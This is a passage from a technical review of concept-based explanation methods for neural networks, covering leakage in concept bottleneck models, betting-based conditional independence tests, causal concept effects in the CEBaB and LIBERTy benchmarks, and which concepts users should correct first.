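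A more direct test is to round a model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 and see whether its accuracy falls. Rounding changes none of the yes-or-no answers, so any fall comes from the exact size of the scores. Skirzyński and colleagues did this for models whose concepts came from automated methods such as CLIP. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they replaced the scores with the true concepts. That replacement lowered the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy by 5 to 15 points on average, depending on the concept list. They attribute the fall from rounding to leakage, but rounding also discards legitimate information about the detector's certainty and gives the final layer more extreme values than it saw in training, so leakage may not account for all of it.

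### Removing leakage with yes-or-no scores

Rounding scores to yes or no removes the leak in the four-species example, because 0.7 and 0.8 both become "yes", but other leaks can remain. Suppose a concept is present in half of the photographs of each of two species, and its detector is always right for species A but always answers "yes" for species B. When the concept is absent, the answer reveals the species, so the detector leaks half a bit on average even though its answers are binary. Over 112 concepts, small differences in error rates between species could add up to a lot of information about the label.

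This may explain why Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in binary scores while Parisini and colleagues say there is none. The models that Parisini and colleagues call leak-free also use independent training. Their final layers learn from true concepts, so they cannot learn which errors go with which species.

### Penalising information that the concept does not explain

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires a score to carry information about its concept but does not prevent it from carrying other information. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ carries about the image X once the true concept Cⱼ is known.

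For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and grows with the squared distance from that target. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score. If two red-breasted species have average scores of 2.9 and 3.1, the noise hides most of the difference, and a score provides less than 0.01 bits of information about which of the two species the bird belongs to.

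Almudévar and colleagues tested the model with properties they had left off the concept list. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about these properties that the scores remove once the listed concepts are known. On Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape. The listed concepts were the object's colour and size, and the unlisted properties in the table were the colours of the floor and wall. For the birds, they listed 12 of the 27 groups of attributes.

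| Model | Shapes3D, leakage | Shapes3D, accuracy | Birds, leakage | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Binary scores, predicted in sequence | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
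| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

For the binary model, the leakage figures describe the scores before rounding, so they overstate what its final layer receives.

The bottleneck model named every shape correctly from scores that were meant to represent only colour and size. When binary scores or a strong penalty blocked the extra information, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes, so the earlier accuracy came almost entirely from leakage.

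With the weak penalty, the scores contained hardly any information about the floor and wall colours, but the model still named every shape. The measure covers only those colours, so it missed the information about shape that the predictions depended on.

On the bird data, the weak penalty didn't reduce accuracy, and the strong one lowered it by about four points. Concept accuracy fell only slightly under the strong penalty, from 96.3% to 95.8%. Some leakage remained because the penalty discourages extra information but doesn't eliminate it.

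### Penalising all information about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises I(X;C), the mutual information between X and the predicted concepts C, and rewards the information that C carries about the label. Unlike the Minimal model's penalty, this one does not depend on the true concept, so it also penalises information that a concept should contain.

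The two versions of the method raised the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck model on the bird photographs from 70.8% to 72.7% and 72.6%. On aPY, another image collection with annotated attributes, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.0% and 86.0%. The oracle impurity score on the birds fell from 4.69 to about 2.0, which Galliamov and colleagues interpret as a large reduction in leakage.

That interpretation is doubtful because OIS is the measure that stays above zero for models without leakage. In the same comparison, an independently trained model with binary scores had an OIS of 3.77, almost double the new method's, though it should not leak by Parisini and colleagues' reasoning. Higher accuracy doesn't confirm the interpretation either, because the new method explicitly rewards information about the label, and leaked information would also raise accuracy.

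Galliamov and colleagues also report that some ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the image than their regularised versions. They suggest that the ordinary models compress too much and lose useful features. If so, total information about the image is a poor guide to leakage, and the penalised quantity, I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), is closer to what needs to be removed.

### Is some leakage worth keeping?

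Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, if a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to that list may be unable to recognise reptiles. On the bird photographs, removing concepts harmed independently trained models more than models that could leak. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts, and proposes training models to predict well when every concept has been corrected.

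The results on robot images support the claim about accuracy, since extra information helped when the concept list was incomplete. With a complete list, the ordinary bottleneck model and the concept embedding model were about equally accurate before any corrections (84.5% and 84.2%). With a list that omitted some types of feet, the ordinary model reached 77.6% and the embedding model 85.8%.

The case for allowing leakage is weaker when the concepts are meant to explain the model's predictions. Critics object that a user who sees only the concept scores cannot reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This reply seems to confuse the true label with the model's output. An incomplete list cannot fully account for the true label, but if the final layer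 receives only faithful concept values, those values completely determine the output. Such a model may often be wrong, but a user can see which concepts led to the wrong answer.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive a tumour looks in a local tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase those signs. In a ranking of the concepts, tumour grade would be ranked on the combined importance of grade and spread.

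One compromise is to keep the extra information in a separate, unnamed channel in the model. Almudévar and colleagues suggest combining this channel with their penalty, which would keep the extra information out of the named scores but still let the final layer use it. The explanation could then show how much of the prediction depends on unnamed information. Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts, so developers would have to check how much the channel contributes.

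## Testing a concept's importance with the other concepts taken into account

The rankings so far score each concept but do not limit how often an irrelevant concept is kept, which a statistical test can do. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) test whether a fixed classifier's output depends on a concept, and they control the probability of falsely claiming that it does.

Most of the classifiers tested are vision-language models such as CLIP, which compare an image's embedding with the embedding of the text "A photo of a" followed by each class name. The user lists about 20 concepts, and the same model scores each one by its similarity to the image, as in LaBo. The tests use the classifier's own outputs, so they don't require training a simpler model to imitate it.

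### Three hypotheses

Let Ŷ be the output for one class, such as the score for "dog". Let Zⱼ be the score of concept j, and Z₋ⱼ the scores of all the other listed concepts. Each test starts from a null hypothesis that the concept does not matter, and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it.

- *Global:* Ŷ ⊥ Zⱼ. Over the whole population of inputs, the output is independent of the concept.
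- *Global conditional:* Ŷ ⊥ Zⱼ | Z₋ⱼ. To someone who knows the other concepts' scores, this one gives no further information about the output.
- *Local conditional:* Ŷ(S ∪ {j}) has the same distribution as Ŷ(S). Here S is a set of other concepts, and Ŷ(S) is the output for a random input that shares its scores on S with the input to be explained. Fixing concept j's score as well makes no difference to the outputs.

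In the language of the earlier sections, the global hypothesis is I(Ŷ;Zⱼ) = 0 and the global conditional one is I(Ŷ;Zⱼ|Z₋ⱼ) = 0.

Teneggi and Sulam prove that checking whether a linear classifier's weights are at right angles to a concept's vector is not enough to tell whether the concept matters to the classifier's predictions. If embeddings are spread evenly over the unit sphere, for example, the components in two perpendicular directions are dependent, because a value near 1 in one forces a value near 0 in the other.

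### Betting on the real value

The global conditional test processes one input at a time:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose a stake v between 0 and 1 and a function ρ that rates how well a combination of output and concept scores fits the pattern so far. Both choices may use earlier inputs only.
3. Record the next input's output and concept scores.
4. Draw a substitute for Zⱼ from its distribution given the other concepts' scores, without looking at the output.
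5. Apply ρ to the combination with the real value and to the one with the substitute. Convert the difference into a payoff κ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the real value fits better.
6. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ.
7. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false positive. For α = 0.05, the target is 20. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

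The average payoff is zero if the null hypothesis is true, because the real value fits the output no better than the substitute. If the null hypothesis is false, training can fit ρ to the relationship between the concept and the output, and the wealth tends to grow.

Teneggi and Sulam build ρ from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. For a given combination, ρ is its average similarity to earlier real combinations minus its average similarity to earlier combinations with substitutes. The global test makes substitutes by swapping concept scores between paired inputs. The local test compares outputs for embeddings drawn with and without the concept's score held fixed.

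### A run on the slippery-road photographs

The slippery-road classifier outputs "yes" if the road is wet or icy, regardless of umbrellas. Suppose the bettor always stakes half of their wealth, and the payoff is 1 if only the real value matches the output, −1 if only the substitute does, and 0 otherwise. A win then multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The bettor bets on ice only when the road is not wet, and on "wet road" only when there is no ice.

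When the road is not wet, the output is "yes" exactly if there is ice, so the real value always matches the output. The substitute is "yes" a tenth of the time and differs from the real value in 18% of these photographs, or 9% of all photographs. Each difference is a win that multiplies the wealth by 1.5. Starting from 1, the wealth reaches 17.09 after seven wins and passes 20 at the eighth, which takes 89 photographs on average.

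The substitute for umbrellas goes with wet roads 90% of the time, just as real umbrellas do. The bettor wins on 9% of the photographs and loses on 9%. If the bettor wins, loses, wins and loses again, the bettor's wealth goes to 1.5, 0.75, 1.13 and then 0.56.

| Concept | Wins (conditional test) | Losses (conditional test) | Average photographs to reject, conditional | Average photographs to reject, global |
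|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 16.2% | 0% | 49 | 36 |
| Ice | 9% | 0% | 89 | 178 |
| Umbrellas | 9% | 9% | usually never | about 45 |

The global test rejects the null hypothesis for umbrellas long before it does for ice, because umbrellas share more information with the output. The conditional test finds the two concepts that the classifier uses.

### Stopping early, and turning times into a ranking

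Checking an ordinary p-value after every input and stopping at the first value below 0.05 would produce far more than 5% false positives. The betting test can be checked after every input without this problem. Under the null hypothesis the game is fair, so a bettor who stops on reaching 20 has an average wealth of at most 1. If more than one bettor in 20 reached that target, the average would be above 1. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality.

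Stopping early also saves computation. A conventional randomization test draws substitutes for the whole dataset about 100 times, whereas the betting test draws one per input and stops once there is enough evidence.

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how soon the test rejects. They raise the target to account for the number of concepts. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first concept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on down to 20 for the last. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false, at or below 5%. The procedure can be overcautious. If all 20 concepts stopped at a wealth of 300, it would reject nothing, even though it could reject all 20 with the same guarantee.

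The guarantee covers which concepts are on the list but not their order. Teneggi and Sulam describe guarantees for rejection times as an open question. The order depends on the data as well as the rule. If ice were as common as wet roads, flipping either concept would change half of the answers, but the test would need 32 photographs for ice and 89 for wet roads, because umbrellas already provide most of the information that wet roads do.

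### Coloured digits, and a concept missing from the list

Teneggi and Sulam checked the tests against a known answer using synthetic images of coloured digits. In these images, the number of red threes depends on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, and the number of green fives depends on the number of blue zeros. They trained a network on 50,000 of the images to count the digits, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and then tested whether its count of red threes depended on its counts of other digits.

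The global and conditional results differed for blue zeros. The count of red threes depends on them globally, but not once the other counts are known. With a Gaussian kernel, the conditional test kept false rejections for blue zeros under control. With a linear kernel, it rejected almost nothing, even where there was a real dependence. With only 100 images, the conditional ranking put blue twos, which are irrelevant, ahead of green fives.

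In the local test, green fives mattered only in images with at least one orange three, which matches how the images were made. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential parts of an image, marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam consider this misleading because it hides the dependence on green fives.

But Grad-CAM's result may be closer to what the network uses. The other digits predict the number of red threes only 90% of the time, so a network that is right over 99% of the time must be using the red threes themselves. Adding a green five to an image would then probably leave the count unchanged. The tests find a dependence because the number of red threes is not on the list of concepts. Similarly, if "wet road" were missing from the slippery-road list, the conditional test would find a dependence on umbrellas. A dependence that remains given the listed concepts therefore doesn't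 prove that changing the concept would change the output.

### Animals, birds and everyday objects

Teneggi and Sulam next applied the tests to eight vision-language models. On Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs, they tested 20 attributes for each of ten species. For each species, annotators had marked ten of the attributes as present and the other ten as absent. They compared the tests with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which ranks concepts by their weights in a sparse linear classifier trained on the concept scores.

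| Method | Accuracy of the classifier explained | Agreement between models' rankings | F1 score against annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global test | 99.50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Global conditional test | 99.50% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| PCBM | 95.11% | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Agreement is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The tests have the advantage in accuracy because they leave the original classifier in place. The F1 scores are less impressive because they come from labelling the top ten of 20 concepts as important, and choosing ten at random would score 0.50 on average. The F1 scores also measure whether a species has an attribute rather than whether the model uses it. A model could use "horns" to rule out lions, and the tests would rightly count that as a dependence. One set of annotations also looks wrong, because the published list gives dalmatians the same attributes as elephants,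 including tusks.

On Imagenette, which has ten classes of everyday objects, agreement between models' concept rankings was 0.51 with the global test and 0.54 with the conditional test, compared with 0.45 for PCBM. On both datasets, the conditional test rejected less often than the global one, as expected when concepts overlap.

The local test did much better on the bird photographs. For each of 100 images, Teneggi and Sulam tested seven concepts that were present and seven that were absent. The F1 score was 0.93 when S contained one concept and fell to 0.88 with four, because each further concept adds less. However, the setup made a high score more likely. The seven present concepts were those most typical of the bird's species, and the sampler drew real photographs with matching annotations. Fixing such a concept therefore makes the sample include more birds of that species, and any accurate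 classifier will give their photographs a higher score for the species, whether or not it uses the concept.

### Substitutes from the wrong distribution

The false-positive guarantee assumes that the substitutes come from the correct distribution given the other concepts. In the synthetic experiments, Teneggi and Sulam could sample from it exactly. For Animals with Attributes 2 and Imagenette, they had to estimate it and did not measure the resulting false-positive rate.

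Their estimate gives more weight to images whose other concept scores are close to those of the current input. They set the weights so that the effective number of images was always 2,000. If they used Imagenette's 9,469 training images, each substitute came from the equivalent of about a fifth of them. With 19 other concepts to match, many of these images can't be very similar to the input. Teneggi and Sulam note that a larger effective number weakens the conditioning until the substitutes no longer depend on the other concepts.

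Weak conditioning makes irrelevant concepts look important. If the substitutes for umbrellas ignored whether the road was wet, they would match the output half the time, while real umbrellas match it 86% of the time. The test would then wrongly reject the null hypothesis for umbrellas after about 25 photographs, sooner than it correctly rejects it for wet roads.

A small error in the sampler can cause many false positives. In a simulation in *Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test* (2021), the sampler's standard deviation was off by 4%, and a related test with a target of 10% false positives produced 59.5%. An adjusted version that allowed for the error stayed within the target. According to *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018), the excess over the target cannot be more than the total variation distance between the true and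 estimated distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. But that distance can be large for a whole sample even if the error for each input is small.

### Near-duplicates and rare concepts

Even with a correct sampler, the test can have little power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real dependence. The bettor can win only when the substitute differs from the real value. If umbrellas agreed with wet roads in 99% of the photographs instead of 90%, the test for wet roads would need about 450 photographs instead of 49. If the two always agreed, the test would never reject for either concept.

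Long lists of concepts have the same effect. The scores for 512 sufficiently different phrases are enough to determine a 512-number CLIP embedding. On a typical list of 513 phrases, each score can therefore be calculated exactly from the other 512, so no conditional test could find any concept important.

The bettor seldom has a chance to win when a concept is rare. If ice were in 1% of the photographs, the test would need about 810 photographs on average. Teneggi and Sulam used at most 800 images per conditional test on real photographs, so the simplified bettor would miss such a concept nearly half the time. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter.

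### No test works without assumptions

Better statistical methods cannot remove the need for a sampler or some other assumption. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved this for continuous variables. If a test keeps its false positive rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, then its probability of detecting any real dependence is also at most α. It therefore does no better than rejecting the null hypothesis at random with probability α.

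A continuous score can carry information in its later digits. Suppose the tenth decimal place of one concept's score determined both a second concept and the output. The second concept and the output would then be independent given the exact score, but no realistic sample could distinguish this case from one where they still depend on each other given the score.

The result does not apply if the distribution of the concept given the others is known, as the betting test assumes. It also does not apply if the other concepts take only discrete values such as yes and no, because the experimenter can test each combination separately. But 19 yes-or-no concepts have 524,288 combinations, far more than any of these datasets could cover. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) instead assumes that the distributions change smoothly with the other variables.

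Most practical tests meet a weaker standard than the one Shah and Peters consider. As the sample grows, their false-positive rate settles at or below α for each distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, but no single sample size is enough for all of these distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that for every such test there are dependences it detects barely more often than α, however large the sample. This limit is less severe than Shah and Peters's, since Sutherland also constructs a test that does at least slightly better than chance against every dependence. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) identifies estimating how the variables' averages depend on what is already known as the main practical difficulty.

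### Later tests for features and clusters

Two later methods apply error control to a network's internal features, which have no names until someone interprets them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate the correlations between the features but are generated without the label. A linear classifier receives the features and their knockoffs, and the method keeps a feature only if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by enough. The method kept 129 of 512 features from a small language model as related to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of 10% false discoveries.

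Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but they may include near-duplicates and weak signals that the method missed. The guarantee is also uncertain, because the knockoffs rely on a Gaussian model of the features, while sparse features are mostly zero. One selected feature was active in only 5% of the texts. The target was the true sentiment, so the result does not show which features drive the model's output.

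CUTTIE, introduced in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), addresses the problem of near-duplicates. It groups a layer's correlated units into a tree of clusters and tests the whole layer first. It tests a smaller cluster only if it has rejected the null hypothesis for the larger cluster containing it, and it requires stronger evidence for smaller clusters. This keeps the probability of any false rejection in the tree below α. In the slippery-road example, such a procedure could report "wet road or umbrellas" as a cluster even if the two were exact copies.

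CUTTIE uses Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure, which does not need a sampler. The measure predicts both the target and the cluster's units from the remaining units, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. Like AnyBottle's score, it therefore misses the exclusive-or rule in the headlight example. In a model that predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA, CUTTIE found clusters whose patterns matched known regulatory motifs. Like Enkhbayar's method, CUTTIE tests for a link with the measured target, though it can also use scores that reflect how much the model relies on each unit.

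A statistically significant result can also mislead because even an untrained network can appear to encode concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

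## Changing a concept and measuring the prediction

The betting test can find that an output depends on a concept even when changing the concept would not affect the output. The direct check is to change the concept, hold the rest of the input fixed and record the classifier's prediction.

### The average effect, and how to make the changed images

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average output with the concept put in minus the average with it taken out. The effect depends on how the images are produced. For example, pasting the same car into every photograph gives different images from photographing streets with cars.

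In the slippery-road example, the effects are 0.9 for wet roads, 0.5 for ice and 0 for umbrellas, the same as the shares of answers that changed when each concept was flipped. A simpler score compares the photographs that happen to have a concept with those that lack it. It gives the same values for wet roads and ice, but 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72 for umbrellas. The top two concepts by this score would again include umbrellas instead of ice.

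Goyal and colleagues could compute the exact effect only for images they had built themselves, such as coloured bars or scenes with a pasted object. For other images, they trained a variational autoencoder, a generative network also used in the first version of Information Pursuit, with the class and the concept as extra inputs. For one estimate, they drew random values for everything else, generated an image with the concept and another without it, and compared the classifier's outputs. For the other, they encoded a real photograph and generated a version with the concept flipped.

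The table compares both estimates with the exact effect. Its last two columns give the simple difference between groups and the score from TCAV, the method based on directions in a network's activations. For the bars, which are horizontal or vertical, the concept is the colour red. For the rooms, which are bathrooms or showers, the concept is a pasted object.

| Task | Share with the concept, by class | Exact effect | Random images | Real images, flipped | Simple difference | TCAV |
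|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The estimate from random images is close to the exact effect in every row. Flipping the concept in real images gives about half of the true effect in the two most unbalanced cases, and almost none of it in the third row. Generated images are therefore not automatically a safe reference. A generator trained on correlated data can also add the wrong objects, such as cars when asked for bicycles.

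Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generator. The estimated effect should be large when the concept is the class label itself, and near zero when it is a made-up label attached to images at random. On coloured digits, the effect of the random label was 0.003. A generator can pass both checks and still represent the concept of interest incorrectly.

### Restaurant reviews that people edited

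Text has an advantage over photographs because a person can rewrite a sentence. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) at a time. An edit could make the aspect positive or negative, or remove any mention of it. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

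These edits show how much each aspect matters to human readers and to a classifier. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the rating predicted by the language model BERT by 1.90. The increases were 0.98 and 1.42 for service, and 0.93 and 1.27 for ambiance. Abraham and colleagues consider the human and BERT results well aligned, but BERT seems to overestimate the effects of service and ambiance by more than a third.

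The collection is meant to grade explanation methods. For each pair of texts, the true effect is the classifier's output after the edit minus its output before. An explanation method must predict this effect without seeing the edited text, and its error is the distance between the predicted and true effects, averaged over all pairs. Comparing effects for each text separately avoids the problem that positive and negative effects can cancel out and make an average effect zero.

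Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.3, so the effect on the two classes is (−0.6, +0.6).

| Predicted effect | Cosine distance (direction) | Difference in size | Euclidean distance (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, +0.3) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (+0.6, −0.6) | 2 | 0 | 1.70 |

They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older recurrent network (an LSTM) to predict the overall rating, each with five random seeds. The baseline looks up a different review whose aspects match those of the edited text, and uses the classifier's output on that review in place of the output on the edit. These are the errors for BERT with five rating classes:

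| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Looks up a matching review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a logistic regression from aspects to outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Removes the aspect from BERT's activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Simple difference | Compares reviews with and without the value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
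| CausaLM | Trains a second network that cannot detect the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Moves the activations in the aspect's direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit by Shapley values | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Only S-Learner and INLP beat the baseline on any measure. TCAV was no better than a random guess at predicting the direction of an effect, and ConceptSHAP was worse. S-Learner, a simple model of the outputs that includes every aspect, had the lowest combined error for all four classifiers.

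The comparison puts some methods at a disadvantage. The baseline and S-Learner take into account whether an edit makes the food better or worse, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP do not. INLP and CausaLM are also limited to estimating the effect of removing an aspect. Abraham and colleagues had to adapt TCAV and ConceptSHAP because neither was designed to predict the effect of a single edit.

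An edit can also change more than the intended concept. One worker, asked to make a review negative about noise, changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant", and the majority rating fell from three stars to one. The edit added noise but removed the remark about the hotel. When two workers made the same change to the same review, most of the resulting ratings differed by at most one star.

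### Texts from a known causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with explicit rules. Each rule computes one concept from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. In the data on job applications, for example, gender influences an applicant's quality only through education, work experience and similar concepts. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a personal statement of about 300 words. The other two tasks are to diagnose a disease from a forum post and to predict from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work.

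To make a changed text, the program sets one concept to a new value, keeps the noise the same, and recomputes every concept that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes the new text from the same outline and for the same fictional author, with its randomness switched off.

This result measures something different from CEBaB's. If gender influences education, changing an applicant's gender may also change the degree in the text. A classifier that uses only the degree would then show an effect of gender, even though swapping "he" and "she" would not change its output. Holding education fixed would show which concepts the classifier itself uses, while letting education change would show how its decisions would differ between men and women in a world with these rules.

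Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five classifiers. They measured error as the average of CEBaB's three distances. They also measured order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the greater effect on a class's probability.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
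| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by exact concept values (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (LEACE, one dataset) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method looks for an existing text that has the new concept value and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. It measures similarity inside a network fine-tuned to predict the same label. The error was only 0.16 when the classifier was DeBERTa, probably because the matching network was of a similar kind, but it was 0.48 for GPT-4o.

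Edits by a language model had been the best method on CEBaB, but on the new data they ordered the effects only about as well as chance. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which is what CEBaB measures, while edits to the new data must reflect the consequences of the rules. A method's rank therefore depends on which kind of change the benchmark counts as correct.

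They also compared lists of the three most important concepts, which comes closest to testing a set of kept concepts. The table shows how many of the true top three each method found.

| Method | Violence (Qwen-2.5) | Disease (DeBERTa) | Job applications (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Edits by a language model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LEACE | – | 2 | – |
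| ConceptSHAP | 1 | 1 | – |

Race was the concept missing from both lists for GPT-4o's assessment of job applications. One method listed age instead and the other listed socioeconomic status, so someone checking the model for racial bias would have found nothing in either list to investigate.

Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 react less to demographic concepts, and attribute this to training after the main learning phase. Their figures only partly support the conclusion. GPT-4o did react less to gender in job applications than the rules imply (0.21 against 0.37), but its reaction to a nurse's race was the strongest of the five models (0.72 against 0.48). Neither model had trained on this data, so neither could have learned the invented rules.

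### Which concept should a user correct?

Interventions are easy in a concept bottleneck model because a user can overwrite a concept score and the final layer recomputes the answer. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) studied which scores to correct first. In realistic settings, an informed choice could cut the error to less than a tenth of the existing baseline's with the same number of corrections. The gain varied considerably with the granularity of the corrections, for instance whether a user corrects one concept or a whole group, such as all the wing colours.

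One simple rule is to correct the concept whose prediction is least certain. Another is to correct the concept expected to change the output most. Suppose the slippery-road classifier receives probabilities from a concept detector and outputs the probability that the road is wet or icy. For one photograph, the detector gives 0.3 for "wet road", 0.5 for "umbrellas" and 0.1 for "ice", so the output is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37.

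If the road turns out to be wet, the output rises by 0.63, and if dry, it falls by 0.27. The probabilities of wet and dry are 0.3 and 0.7, so the expected size of the change is 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.378.

| Concept | Predicted probability | Uncertainty (bits) | Expected change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.378 |
| Umbrellas | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ice | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.126 |

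The uncertainty rule corrects umbrellas first, although they cannot affect the answer, while the other rule starts with the wet road. In this example, the expected change equals 2p(1 − p) times the effect of switching the concept from absent to present, so it combines the detector's uncertainty with the concept's influence. Both rules miss confident mistakes. If the detector gave a wet road a probability of only 0.01, the expected change would be 0.018, and the user would check the ice first.

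Setting a concept to its true value measures the benefit of correcting it, which is not the same as its influence on the original answer. Suppose the detector always recognises wet roads but misses half of the ice. Correcting "wet road" never changes an answer, and correcting "ice" changes 2.5% of them. Flipping the detected value of "wet road" changes 95% of the answers, because the detector reports ice in only 5% of the photographs, and flipping that of "ice" changes 50%. Ranking concepts by the benefit of correction would put "wet road", the classifier's most influential concept, last, tied with "umbrella", because the detector makes no mistakes about it. The correction curves of the Matryoshka models measure the same benefit.

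On the bird data, the "true" values can also reveal the species, because they come from a majority vote within it. Correcting the belly colour of a bird photographed from behind therefore supplies a fact about its species that nobody could see in the picture. A correction can also make the prediction worse if the score had leaked useful information, because overwriting the score erases that information.

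Setting concepts to wrong values on purpose is a better test of whether a model uses them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should react less both when they are corrected and when they are made wrong. When every concept was wrong, accuracy fell less for concept embedding models than for LDCBM, a bottleneck model that ties concepts to groups of the network's filters. The paper acknowledges that the larger capacity of LDCBM's bottleneck may instead explain its stronger reaction.

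The experimenter also has to choose how large a change to make. As Almudévar and colleagues describe, an intervention on an ordinary bottleneck model acts on a raw score, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability. A score of about 2.9 gives a probability of 95%, but no finite score gives a probability of exactly 1. A more extreme score will usually have a larger effect on the prediction.

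### Features that match one concept and change several

Sparse autoencoders, which AnyBottle uses to find its candidates, also provide a way to change concepts inside a language model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature that matches one concept can change only that concept. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). In two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they found the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with each value.

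By the usual measures, the features looked well separated. One of these measures is based on entropy. For each feature, it takes the feature's importance for predicting each concept and computes

D = 1 − H(importance),

with the entropy scaled so that its maximum is 1. A feature that helps to predict only one concept has D = 1, and one that is equally useful for all four has D = 0. Nearly all the autoencoders scored close to 1.

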